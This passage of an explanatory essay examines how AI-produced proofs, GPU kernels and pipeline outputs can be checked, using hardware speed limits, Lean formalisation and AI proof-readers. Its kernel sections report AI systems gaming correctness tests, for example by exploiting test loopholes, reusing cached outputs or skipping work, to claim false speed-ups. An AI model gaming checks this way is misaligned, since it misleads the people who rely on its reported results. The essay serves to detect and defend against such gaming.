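When the physicists checked that equipment piece by piece, they found a fibre-optic cable that was not fully plugged in. It carried the time signal from a GPS receiver, and the bad connection delayed the signal by more than 70 nanoseconds. This made the clock at Gran Sasso slow, so the neutrinos looked early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the other direction, hiding part of the first error. After correcting both, the team found no significant difference from the speed of light.

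The sceptics were right from the first day that the result was wrong, but they couldn't tell from this that the cable was at fault. Their alarm justified the search of the apparatus that settled the matter.

### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a method for multiplying whole numbers that contradicted what nearly every expert believed. The school method takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, or a million million steps if each has a million digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that about *n* log *n* steps would be enough, or roughly 20 million for million-digit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed the conjecture in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, no one had thought multiplication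 could be done in roughly *n* steps, as addition can.

People trust such limits partly because they look neat. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the example of planning the shortest tour of a set of cities. A fast method known since 1976 never gives a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Because 1.5 is a "pretty number", a proof that nobody could improve on it would have surprised few people, and some tried to find one. In 2020 Anna Karlin and colleagues lowered the 1.5 by 1/10<sup>36</sup>.

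Experts were also too sure that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls his colleagues' "extreme confidence" in this. He had been sceptical, though he had no strong argument for a higher exponent. In November 2026 OpenAI posted a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

There was better evidence than neatness that *n* log *n* is the limit for ordinary multiplication. In 2019 Peyman Afshani and colleagues showed that no circuit can beat *n* log *n* if a central conjecture about sending data through networks is true. A referee could have argued that OpenAI's result proved too much because it contradicts that conjecture. But the conjecture is unproven, so it could equally be false.

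The new method takes about *n*(log *n*)<sup>1−ε</sup> steps, where ε was 2<sup>−182</sup> in the first version. Even if each number had as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, the saving under this formula would be less than one part in 10<sup>54</sup>. Nobody can test the claim by timing the method, so the evidence has to come from the argument.

David Harvey, who helped develop the 2021 method, was among the few people with the background to judge the new one quickly. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he calls the bound "utterly ridiculous". He writes that the release contained other astonishing results, but that "most of them were at least supposed to be true". Two weeks after the release, he nevertheless concluded that the claim was plausible.

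Harvey tried to read the papers but soon gave up. He then questioned Claude about the main one until he understood parts of the argument. The argument built on his own method and seemed to lead to a bound of the right form. He also noted that OpenAI had a serious track record, and thought that if the proof were wrong, someone using AI to read it would probably have said so by then.

This is better understood as a change in the prior odds than as a check of the steps, since Harvey says he had not checked most of the details. A claim to beat *n* log *n* from an unknown author might deserve odds of 1 to 99, or worse. This one came from a system that had also produced many machine-checked proofs, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the 722 manuscripts for errors. Harvey knew of no Lean proof of the multiplication result but expected one fairly soon. He said such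 a proof would greatly increase his confidence if an expert had also checked the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

Experts accepted another surprise much faster. The exponential-time hypothesis says that every method for solving 3SAT puzzles with *n* variables needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Many other results about hard problems depend on it. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, together with a Lean proof. (The new method is still far too slow to show that P = NP.)

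The computer scientist Lance Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he wrote that he had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Besides the Lean proof, Anthropic had already released a separate paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version of the argument. It is hard to simplify the proof of a theorem one has misread, so a simpler version by someone who knows the field guards against misreading, which Lean does not.

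### A proof that everyone expected to exist

The same release contained a proof that L = BPL. The equality was expected, and the only surprise was that someone had finally proved it. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, enough to keep track of a few positions in its input. BPL is the class it can solve with equally little memory if it may also toss coins and occasionally give a wrong answer.

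Coins might help, for example, when a computer has to determine whether a path connects two junctions in a maze. The computer can start at one junction, wander at random and check whether it reaches the other. It has to store only its position, its destination and how long it has been walking. In 2005 Omer Reingold published a method for this problem that needs no coins. According to OpenAI's theorem, coins are unnecessary for every problem in BPL.

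Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the truth of L = BPL was "never in serious doubt", although a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. Fortnow (2026), in Computational Complexity's *Open No More*, first reacted to the release as a whole, writing that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

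Judging whether the conclusion was plausible was therefore unlikely to raise a false alarm, but it was also unlikely to expose a bad proof. A flawed proof of L = BPL would have reached the same conclusion as a valid one, just as Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem reached a true conclusion. Someone who was 99% sure of the theorem beforehand could still reasonably have given a new proof much lower odds of being correct, since many capable people had failed to find one.

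OpenAI at first released this proof without a Lean version. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains why such results are hard to formalise. Human authors routinely say that a computer can obviously carry out some simple operation within the allowed time or memory, but in Lean someone has to prove it for a particular model of a computer. The post's example is a short proof by Clemens Lautemann. Claude could formalise the clever part without much trouble. It was very complicated to formalise a claim too obvious to mention on paper, that a computer can quickly combine some strings of bits and test the results. OpenAI published a Lean proof of L = BPL before the post appeared, and an update to the post suggests that readers might ignore it entirely.

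The way some proofs in the release were written worried experts. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years on the unique games conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first impressions of OpenAI's proof, including her complaint that it cited earlier work without discussing why the authors could use it despite known impossibility results. In a paper by a person, that would be a strong warning sign. But this proof came with a Lean version, so the problem was a missing explanation for the reader.

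### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Once Lean has checked every step of a proof, a sceptic should look hardest at the formal statement, because Lean can't check whether it matches the theorem in the paper. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes such a mismatch as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean.

Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the strictness of the check. Suppose again that the odds of a surprising claim being true start at 1 to 99, and that the checker passes only 0.01% of unsound proofs. Now suppose that for another 1% of false claims, someone has proved a true formal statement that differs from the claim. The share of false claims that pass rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the chance that a claim that passes is true falls from 99% to about 50%.

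Fermat's Last Theorem is false if the variables may be zero. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI system that allows zero by mistake and produces a formally certified disproof in which every step is correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a short piece of code with the same fault. Lean accepts the code because a statement can be well formed even if it is false. It would reject any attempted proof of that statement but accept a disproof.

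If someone appeared to disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, people would reread the statement for mistakes. A mistake there that makes a hard theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof looks like the result everyone was hoping for.

The formal statement is sometimes a smaller result than the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's release came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases, or one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, though a reader might have assumed that it did.

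The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or stop being well behaved, after a finite time. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but Lean has not checked the argument that people will read and perhaps reuse.

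Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about all possible texts, and a person can still check one short statement. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N*<sup>*o*(1)</sup> (Rousseau, 2026) gives a formal proof of a new method for finding the smallest prime factor of a number. The proof is about 35,000 lines long, but a reader has to check only a 13-line statement, which relies on nothing outside Lean's standard mathematics library.

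Other statements are much harder to check. At the time of Xena's post, one formal version of the Hodge conjecture depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. The company Axiom Math has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

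The author thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom could prove it. This makes sense because the theorem says that its list of groups is complete. If someone had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no correct proof could exist. This reasoning would not catch a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that excluded some simple groups.

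## How both kinds of check perform on work done by AI

Most of AI systems' work comes without a formal proof, so someone has to check it the way people check each other's work. Human checkers do best when they have a precise figure to compare with the result, and they often miss errors in work that looks right. Both findings seem to hold for AI work. The clearest evidence on whole-answer checks comes from computer programs whose speed has a physical limit.

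### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Most AI models run on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. A "kernel" is a small program that performs one task on such a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels save money and electricity, but few people can write them well, so several companies have tried to get AI to write them.

The Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system of this kind on 20 February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, but a few operations had speed-ups of 50 times or more. Every kernel had passed an automatic test that compared its output with PyTorch's.

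Within days, an outside user looked at some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a fault in the test. In some cases this let it avoid the correctness check altogether, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana confirmed the problem, apologised and promised to revise its results, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

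The company later replaced its announcement with the abstract of a new paper. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the bogus kernels had seemed to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch.

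A huge speed-up can be real, though. Sakana claimed at least a 50-fold gain for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a table of numbers that is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. If the table has 4,096 rows and columns, a program that treats it as an ordinary matrix does about 8,000 times as much arithmetic as one that just multiplies each row of the other matrix by a single number. A checker therefore needs a figure that doesn't depend on how inefficient the old program was.

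### Computing the speed limit

A chip can do only so many operations per second, and it can move only so many bytes per second to and from its memory. The shortest possible time for a task is therefore

*T*<sub>min</sub> = max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes ÷ bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times instead of their sum because the chip can calculate and move data at the same time.

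The tasks that Sakana used come from a test set called KernelBench. Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to it, *KernelBench v0.1*, works out the shortest time in which NVIDIA's H100 chip could multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each entry of the result takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, so the total is 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second, this takes 0.14 milliseconds. The chip must also read two matrices and write a third, at two bytes per number, or about 100 million bytes in all. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds. The longer of these times, 0.14 milliseconds, is the limit, and a program that seems to finish sooner has skipped part of the calculation or been timed incorrectly.

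Real programs should be slower than this, because the formula assumes the chip is never idle. The lab advises looking closely even at a result that only just reaches the limit.

This check doesn't require knowing how a program cheats. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, point out that a detector built around known tricks will miss new ones. They flag any program that runs more than 10% faster than the limit allows. The 10% leaves room for measurement error.

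The limit is most useful for exposing false speed-ups in operations that people have already optimised well. Suppose PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for the matrix product above. A fake that seems twice as fast would appear to take 0.1 milliseconds, which is impossible. But if PyTorch took 2 milliseconds, a fake that seemed ten times as fast would appear to take 0.2 milliseconds and pass the check.

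The check can also raise false alarms if the assumptions behind the limit are wrong. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a legitimate program that uses 16-bit numbers may beat a limit worked out for 32-bit ones, which is why Hari and colleagues used the 16-bit limit. In one KernelBench problem, the operations cancel and the answer is always zero, so a program that just writes zeros will beat the limit and still be correct. Hari and colleagues accept that one could call this a valid optimisation, but they left the problem out because it no longer tested what it was meant to.

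### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA researchers built the speed limit into a scoring system in March 2026. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and worked out *T*<sub>min</sub> for each. If a good existing program takes time *T*<sub>b</sub> and a new one takes *T*<sub>k</sub>, the new program's score is

*S* = (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>) ÷ [(*T*<sub>k</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>) + (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>)]

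A program that matches the existing one's speed scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the existing program takes 100, a new program that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Across the whole set, there was almost no correlation between a program's speed-up over PyTorch and its score, which measures how close the program came to the hardware limit. A program could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware required.

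A program faster than the limit would score more than 1 under the formula. Lin and colleagues treat such a score as a reason to investigate both the program and the limit. This seems right, because their software calculates the limit from the size of the inputs and ignores their values, so it can miss a legitimate shortcut.

Automatic checks during the runs and an AI model that read the code rejected 589 of the AI agents' submissions, or 14.5% of the total. None of these rejections came from the speed limit. The largest group, 259 submissions, had calculated with less precision than the problem required. Such a program still does all the operations, only more roughly, so it can easily stay within the limit. Many of the others had scored well without doing the work. The 14.5% doesn't measure the share of bad submissions caught, because it leaves out any bad submissions that passed.

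So the limit seems to work best alongside other checks. Hari and colleagues combined it with an AI reviewer, which also received a list of the operations that a legitimate program would need. Without this filtering, their reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. They noticed that once an agent had found a trick, its later attempts tended to reuse it, so one missed case could distort many results.

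AI reviewers of code make plenty of mistakes too. In their second paper, the Sakana researchers tuned three AI checkers to predict which kernels would fail. Each checker looked for one kind of fault in a set of 30 kernels, half of them bad. They were right 73% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better.

### Faster than what?

Checking a program against the speed limit can't reveal that it was compared with an unfair baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) had seven AI models write kernels for KernelBench. Under the usual rules, the kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under corrected rules, they were 0.88 times as fast.

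One correction was to turn on a faster kind of arithmetic in PyTorch, which users can enable with a single line of code. Before that, a kernel could beat PyTorch just by using this arithmetic. The other correction was to also test each kernel on inputs with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. This exposed kernels that gave correct answers only for the original kind of input.

One of those kernels had a reported speed-up of 374 times. For that to be real, PyTorch would have had to run at less than 0.3% of the speed the chip allows. The operation was very simple, so a comparison with the hardware limit would probably have exposed this kernel too.

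The unfair baseline was the bigger problem. Correcting it alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. On problems of medium difficulty, the fairer baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. Most of these kernels did the work and ran as fast as reported. Like the 85% headline about black plastic, the speed-up was accurate but wasn't what most users would want to know.

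After both corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch. Two AI models checked the code of all 453, and both flagged the same six as possible cheats. People judged four of those to be cheats, which is less than 1% of the total, though this count leaves out any cheat that only one of the two models flagged.

These results don't show that AI is bad at writing kernels. The models had one round of attempts with no chance to revise, and they date from May 2026. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the medium problems.

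### Reading a proof as a whole or step by step

A proof can't be checked against a physical limit, so most studies of AI-written proofs have examined different ways of reading them. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, published in June, Sun (2026) collected 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems from the FirstProof challenge. Experts had found 11 sound and 10 faulty.

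Sun had AI models read each proof in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the whole proof and gave a verdict. The model could still see every step, so this wasn't a whole-answer check in the sense of testing only the result. In the strictest, a true step check, the model split the proof into small steps and wrote a fuller version of each one, listing which facts came from the proof and which from outside. It could mark a step as verified only if it had a proof or a precise source for every outside fact, and it accepted the whole proof only if it had verified every step.

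The model succeeded on a faulty proof only if it also identified a bad step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| How the model read the proof | Faulty proofs caught (of 10) | Sound proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Whole proof with strict instructions, Codex 5.4 | 8 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
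| Step check with written justifications, Codex 5.4 | 10 | 3 | 18 |

The step check caught all ten faulty proofs, whereas reading the whole proof caught about eight. But ten proofs are too few to settle much, since a method that catches 80% of faulty proofs in the long run would catch all ten about 11% of the time. Reading one sentence at a time gave as many correct verdicts as the full step check, with one more missed faulty proof and one fewer false alarm.

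The three sound proofs that the step check failed to verify all relied on assumptions that specialists take for granted. Two of them solved the same problem by dividing by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's definition allows those entries to be zero, but experts in the field assume they are positive. The third relied on a certain kind of group having a property called linearity, which experts assume although the general definition doesn't require it. The model applied the definitions correctly, but without the field's usual assumptions. It verified the third proof when Sun supplied a reference solution.

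Another result makes the comparison harder to interpret. When Sun asked a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" in each proof, it judged all 21 correctly without a step-by-step procedure. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussions of these problems, which is plausible because FirstProof's solutions are online. Sun discarded and repeated any run of the main experiment whose records showed that the model had come across such material. It is also possible that asking for flaws works better than asking whether a proof is correct.

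The false alarms would matter more if most proofs were sound. If 10 of 100 proofs were faulty and the rates in the table held, the step check would flag all 10 and about 25 sound ones, so roughly seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Reading the whole proof with GPT-5.4 would do no better, with about 8 correct flags and 22 false ones.

### When stricter instructions make a checker worse

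A larger study, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), found that asking for a step-by-step check can lower accuracy. It tested six AI models on three collections of AI-written proofs that people had graded. The proofs were for olympiad-style problems, which were easier than Sun's. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. Guessing gives 50%, and the models averaged between 77% and 88%.

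Each model judged the proofs under three sets of instructions. One gave little guidance, one supplied a marking scheme and one required a strict step-by-step check. Under the strict instructions, the models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but rejected so many correct ones that balanced accuracy fell, by as much as 27% for GPT-5.2. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. Accuracy fell even though two of the collections counted anything short of full marks as incorrect, which should favour a strict marker.

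This doesn't contradict Sun's result, in which the step check also rejected some sound proofs. In both studies, part of the apparent improvement in error detection comes from rejecting more work overall. People are similarly more ready to reject an argument when they disbelieve its conclusion.

The smaller models typically missed errors in two ways. They either repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument and credited the author with it. To counter this, the researchers used an AI agent to develop 12 sets of instructions for finding errors in different ways. Under one set, the model had to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. Under another, it had to look for a counterexample to each lemma, which amounts to a whole-answer check on each part of the proof.

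At least one of the 12 instructions led a small model to the right error in 137 of 140 incorrect proofs, while the strictest one alone did so in only 108. This supports using varied checks, although the agent had tuned the instructions on these same proofs, and rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 led to an objection would cause many false alarms. The instructions for strict reading and for finding counterexamples to lemmas led to different verdicts on 51% of the problems. Since the first was for finding bad steps and the second for finding false statements, this hints that the two kinds of check don't overlap much, though two checks can also disagree because one of them is wrong.

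Naik and colleagues then developed a better way to combine the verdicts. The model judged each proof 12 times, five times under one general set of instructions and once under each of seven specialised ones, and accepted the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one of the collections, this raised the balanced accuracy of the smallest Qwen model from 75.5% to 85.2%. It also raised the share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict three times in a row, from 77% to 92%. The model had been unreliable partly because it gave different verdicts on the same proof, as the radiologists did with the same mammogram.

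### Polished proofs

When Terence Tao said in March 2026 that AI can't smell bad mathematics, he also warned that its flawed proofs can look perfect.

When a person writes a proof, its style is some evidence of its quality, because people who use the right notation and cite the right theorems have usually studied the subject and make fewer basic mistakes. A language model can learn that style from published papers even if it can't solve the problem. If its faulty proofs look as polished as its sound ones, readers can't use polish to tell them apart.

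One of Sun's faulty proofs made false claims about an unfamiliar area of mathematics look rigorous, and all three simpler methods repeatedly accepted it. The step check caught it, probably because the model had to find support for each outside theorem. The readers were AI models, so this doesn't show that a specialist would have been fooled.

Later models have made Tao's doubts about what AI can do out of date. Sun notes that an OpenAI model has disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's October release then included many proofs that Lean accepts. To find such proofs, a system probably needs some ability to tell promising arguments from hopeless ones, even if that ability works differently from a mathematician's.

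Tao's warning about appearances has held up better, and the usual cues can now also make a correct proof look wrong. The sign error in OpenAI's paper on the Hodge conjecture didn't stand out from the text around it, while the company's correct proof of the unique games conjecture left out an explanation that experts expected. Experts may learn new cues as they read more AI-written proofs, provided they find out which proofs were wrong. Until then, testing what an argument implies is safer than judging how it looks. For example, a proof that 3SAT is hard, whether written by a person or an AI, must be wrong if the same argument also applies to 2SAT, which is easy to solve.

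### Judging research proposals

Judging a research proposal should be harder for AI models than judging a proof, if the conditions for reliable intuition apply to them too. A model in training can get quick feedback on whether a program runs or an answer is correct, but it may take years to find out whether a proposal was good, and nobody finds out about proposals that were never tried.

The same delay makes this ability hard to measure. A test can compare a model's preferences with those of experts, but when they differ, the model could occasionally be right.

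## Designing a top-level check for an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline splits a task into parts, gives the parts to AI systems and assembles the results into one answer. A top-level check tests that answer as a whole. It can do little for a research proposal but works better when outside facts can contradict the answer, such as when the answer is a cost, a program or a theorem.

Suppose a council uses an AI pipeline to estimate how much it would save by replacing its 20,000 street lamps with LEDs. One AI system counts the lamps in each district, others look up the lamps' power and the price of electricity, and the last writes the report. The table sets out a check on that report. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from people doing other kinds of work.

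| Step | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the expected range before seeing the output, from sources the pipeline did not use | The range may be too wide to expose the error | Data on AI for hiding the answer; analogy with auditing for the range |
| Prefer hard bounds and conserved totals to impressions | Many wrong answers satisfy them | Data on AI-written programs for bounds; analogy with accounts for totals |
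| Ask what else the same argument would prove | It needs a similar case with a known answer | Analogy with mathematics |
| Compare the question answered with the question asked | The request may be vague | Single cases, some from AI |
| Set the threshold from the estimate's own uncertainty | That uncertainty is partly a guess | Arithmetic, and one case from AI |
| Let an alarm start a search for the fault | Searches take time, and about half may find nothing | Analogy with medicine and spaceflight |
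| Do not treat silence as approval | Outside evidence costs money | Data on AI |
| Measure the check with planted errors | Real errors may be different | Data on AI |

### Estimating before the answer arrives

The council's street lighting bill was £3 million last year. If other cities cut theirs by 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the saving should be about £1.8 million, give or take £0.3 million. The checker takes the bill from the council's invoices and the percentage from other cities' accounts, not from the pipeline's own data.

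The checker should do this before reading the report because of anchoring, the tendency of judgments to drift towards a value someone has already seen. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

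Earlier verdicts affect AI judges too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In the few models the researchers examined closely, it seemed to matter little which failing score the prompt gave, so the models may have responded mainly to the hint that the text had already failed.

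On industry data with human labels, an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into errors. A warning to ignore the note helped somewhat on this data, but it did not reduce the drop in scores in a test of one model on one scoring task. Longer reasoning may not help either, since *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that it left anchoring unchanged. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt seemed to help slightly, but that test had only five questions.

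A visible answer can also mislead a checker who redoes the work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models hard problems, with and without a wrong solution that the models had to verify before writing their own. On one set of competition problems, the wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on that set and about six on another, so the strongest current models may lose very little. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong generally did not restore their accuracy.

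Hiding the answer from the checker is therefore safer than warning the checker about it. An AI checker can make its estimate in a new session that contains the question but not the pipeline's output. A program should then compare the estimate with the output, because people can miss even an obvious mismatch, as the captain of the Emirates flight did.

### Bounds, totals and known cases

The council can't save more than its whole bill, so a reported saving of £3.4 million must be wrong if the lamps and prices haven't changed. The district counts must also add up to 20,000 lamps, which would expose a missing district. People can apply these tests without knowing about street lighting, and any two people will get the same result. But a saving of £2.9 million is less than the whole bill and still very unlikely. Similarly, checking against the hardware speed limit caught none of the AI-written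 programs that NVIDIA's tests rejected.

The checker can also run the pipeline on a district that already has LEDs, where the pipeline should find almost no saving. If it reports 60% again, it has probably assumed the saving instead of calculating it. This is the same test as asking whether a proof about 3SAT would also work for 2SAT.

There is some direct evidence that AI checkers do better when they calculate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions with and without the ability to run programs and fetch papers. In the astrophysics papers, it found 91% of the numerical errors with these tools and 79% without them, and 71% of the mathematical errors with them and 55% without. The tools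 made no significant difference in the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer statements that a program could test. Most of the checks were of single statements, so the results support calculation in a top-level check only indirectly.

A model may not use a tool it has been given. Claude could fetch the papers the astrophysicists cited, but it never did. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to read each cited paper. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature. A pipeline should therefore run its outside checks automatically, especially on subjects that the models' training covered less well.

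### The question the pipeline answered

The council wants to know what it will save after paying for the lamps. If the lamps cost £300 each and last 15 years, they cost £400,000 a year, and the net saving is £1.4 million a year. A report that gives £1.8 million passes every test so far, but its figure leaves out the cost of the lamps. The checker can catch this by restating the council's request and then writing down what the final number measures, over what period and after which costs.

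Even a formal proof can leave open whether the intended problem was solved. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved a result about a problem of Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording was vague, and it was unclear whether Aristotle had solved the version Erdős intended. Participants in an online forum worked out which version that was. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to it, and the problem now counts as solved.

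Sometimes the question already has an answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures listed as open and experts evaluated the results. They classed 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, but the other eight were already in the literature. The evidence for this was in other papers, so rereading the arguments would not have revealed it.

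### How large a discrepancy should raise an alarm

If the checker objects to anything more than two standard deviations from the estimate, the acceptable range is £1.2 million to £2.4 million. Assuming that the true saving follows a bell curve around the estimate, the rule performs as follows:

| Reported saving | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---:|
| Correct | 5% |
| 20% too high | 26% |
| 50% too high | 75% |
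| Twice the true figure | 98% |

The weak point is the estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is £0.5 million instead of £0.3 million, the same range will flag 23% of correct answers.

A single threshold for every task would work badly. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote programs for graphics chips. On one task, some early versions seemed more than 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch. The test reused the same memory locations for its inputs, so the programs could store their first output, return it again, and still pass the correctness test. The final program was 93 times as fast as PyTorch.

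On another task, however, Luo and colleagues accepted a speed-up of 1,101 times. The program had to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring entries from a list. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no list had more than 2,048 entries, so the program could return every entry without scoring any, while PyTorch still scored them. A rule that rejected every speed-up above 1,000 would have caught the fakes but also rejected this program. A checker who first worked out how much of the calculation a program could skip would have expected a very large gain on this task.

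### A thousand outputs

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the top-level check has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 20 of the wrong answers and 19 of the 950 correct ones, so about half of its 39 alarms are real.

A step check that finds 70% of the errors would leave 15 on its own. If it and the top-level check miss errors independently, both miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the errors, so 9 remain. If the step check finds everything that the top-level check finds, 15 remain. The top-level check flags 20 wrong answers in both cases, but it removes six extra errors in the first and none in the second.

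Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation *r* between the two checks' misses. If the checks miss shares *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of the errors, the share that both miss is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *r*√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

which here is about 0.18 + 0.224*r*.

| Correlation between misses | Errors left | Extra errors removed by the top-level check |
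|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 9 | 6 |
| 0.4 | about 13.5 | about 1.5 |
| 0.53 (the highest possible here) | 15 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for some AI checkers. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small language models to judge short factual claims with a changed number or name. The correlation between two models' misses averaged 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. At that level, the top-level check in the example would remove one or two extra errors and raise 19 false alarms.

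The correlation can also be negative. If the top-level check focuses on errors that step checks tend to miss, such as omissions and answers to the wrong question, fewer than nine errors could remain. This is a good reason to design the two checks to catch different kinds of errors.

### Why AI checkers miss the same errors

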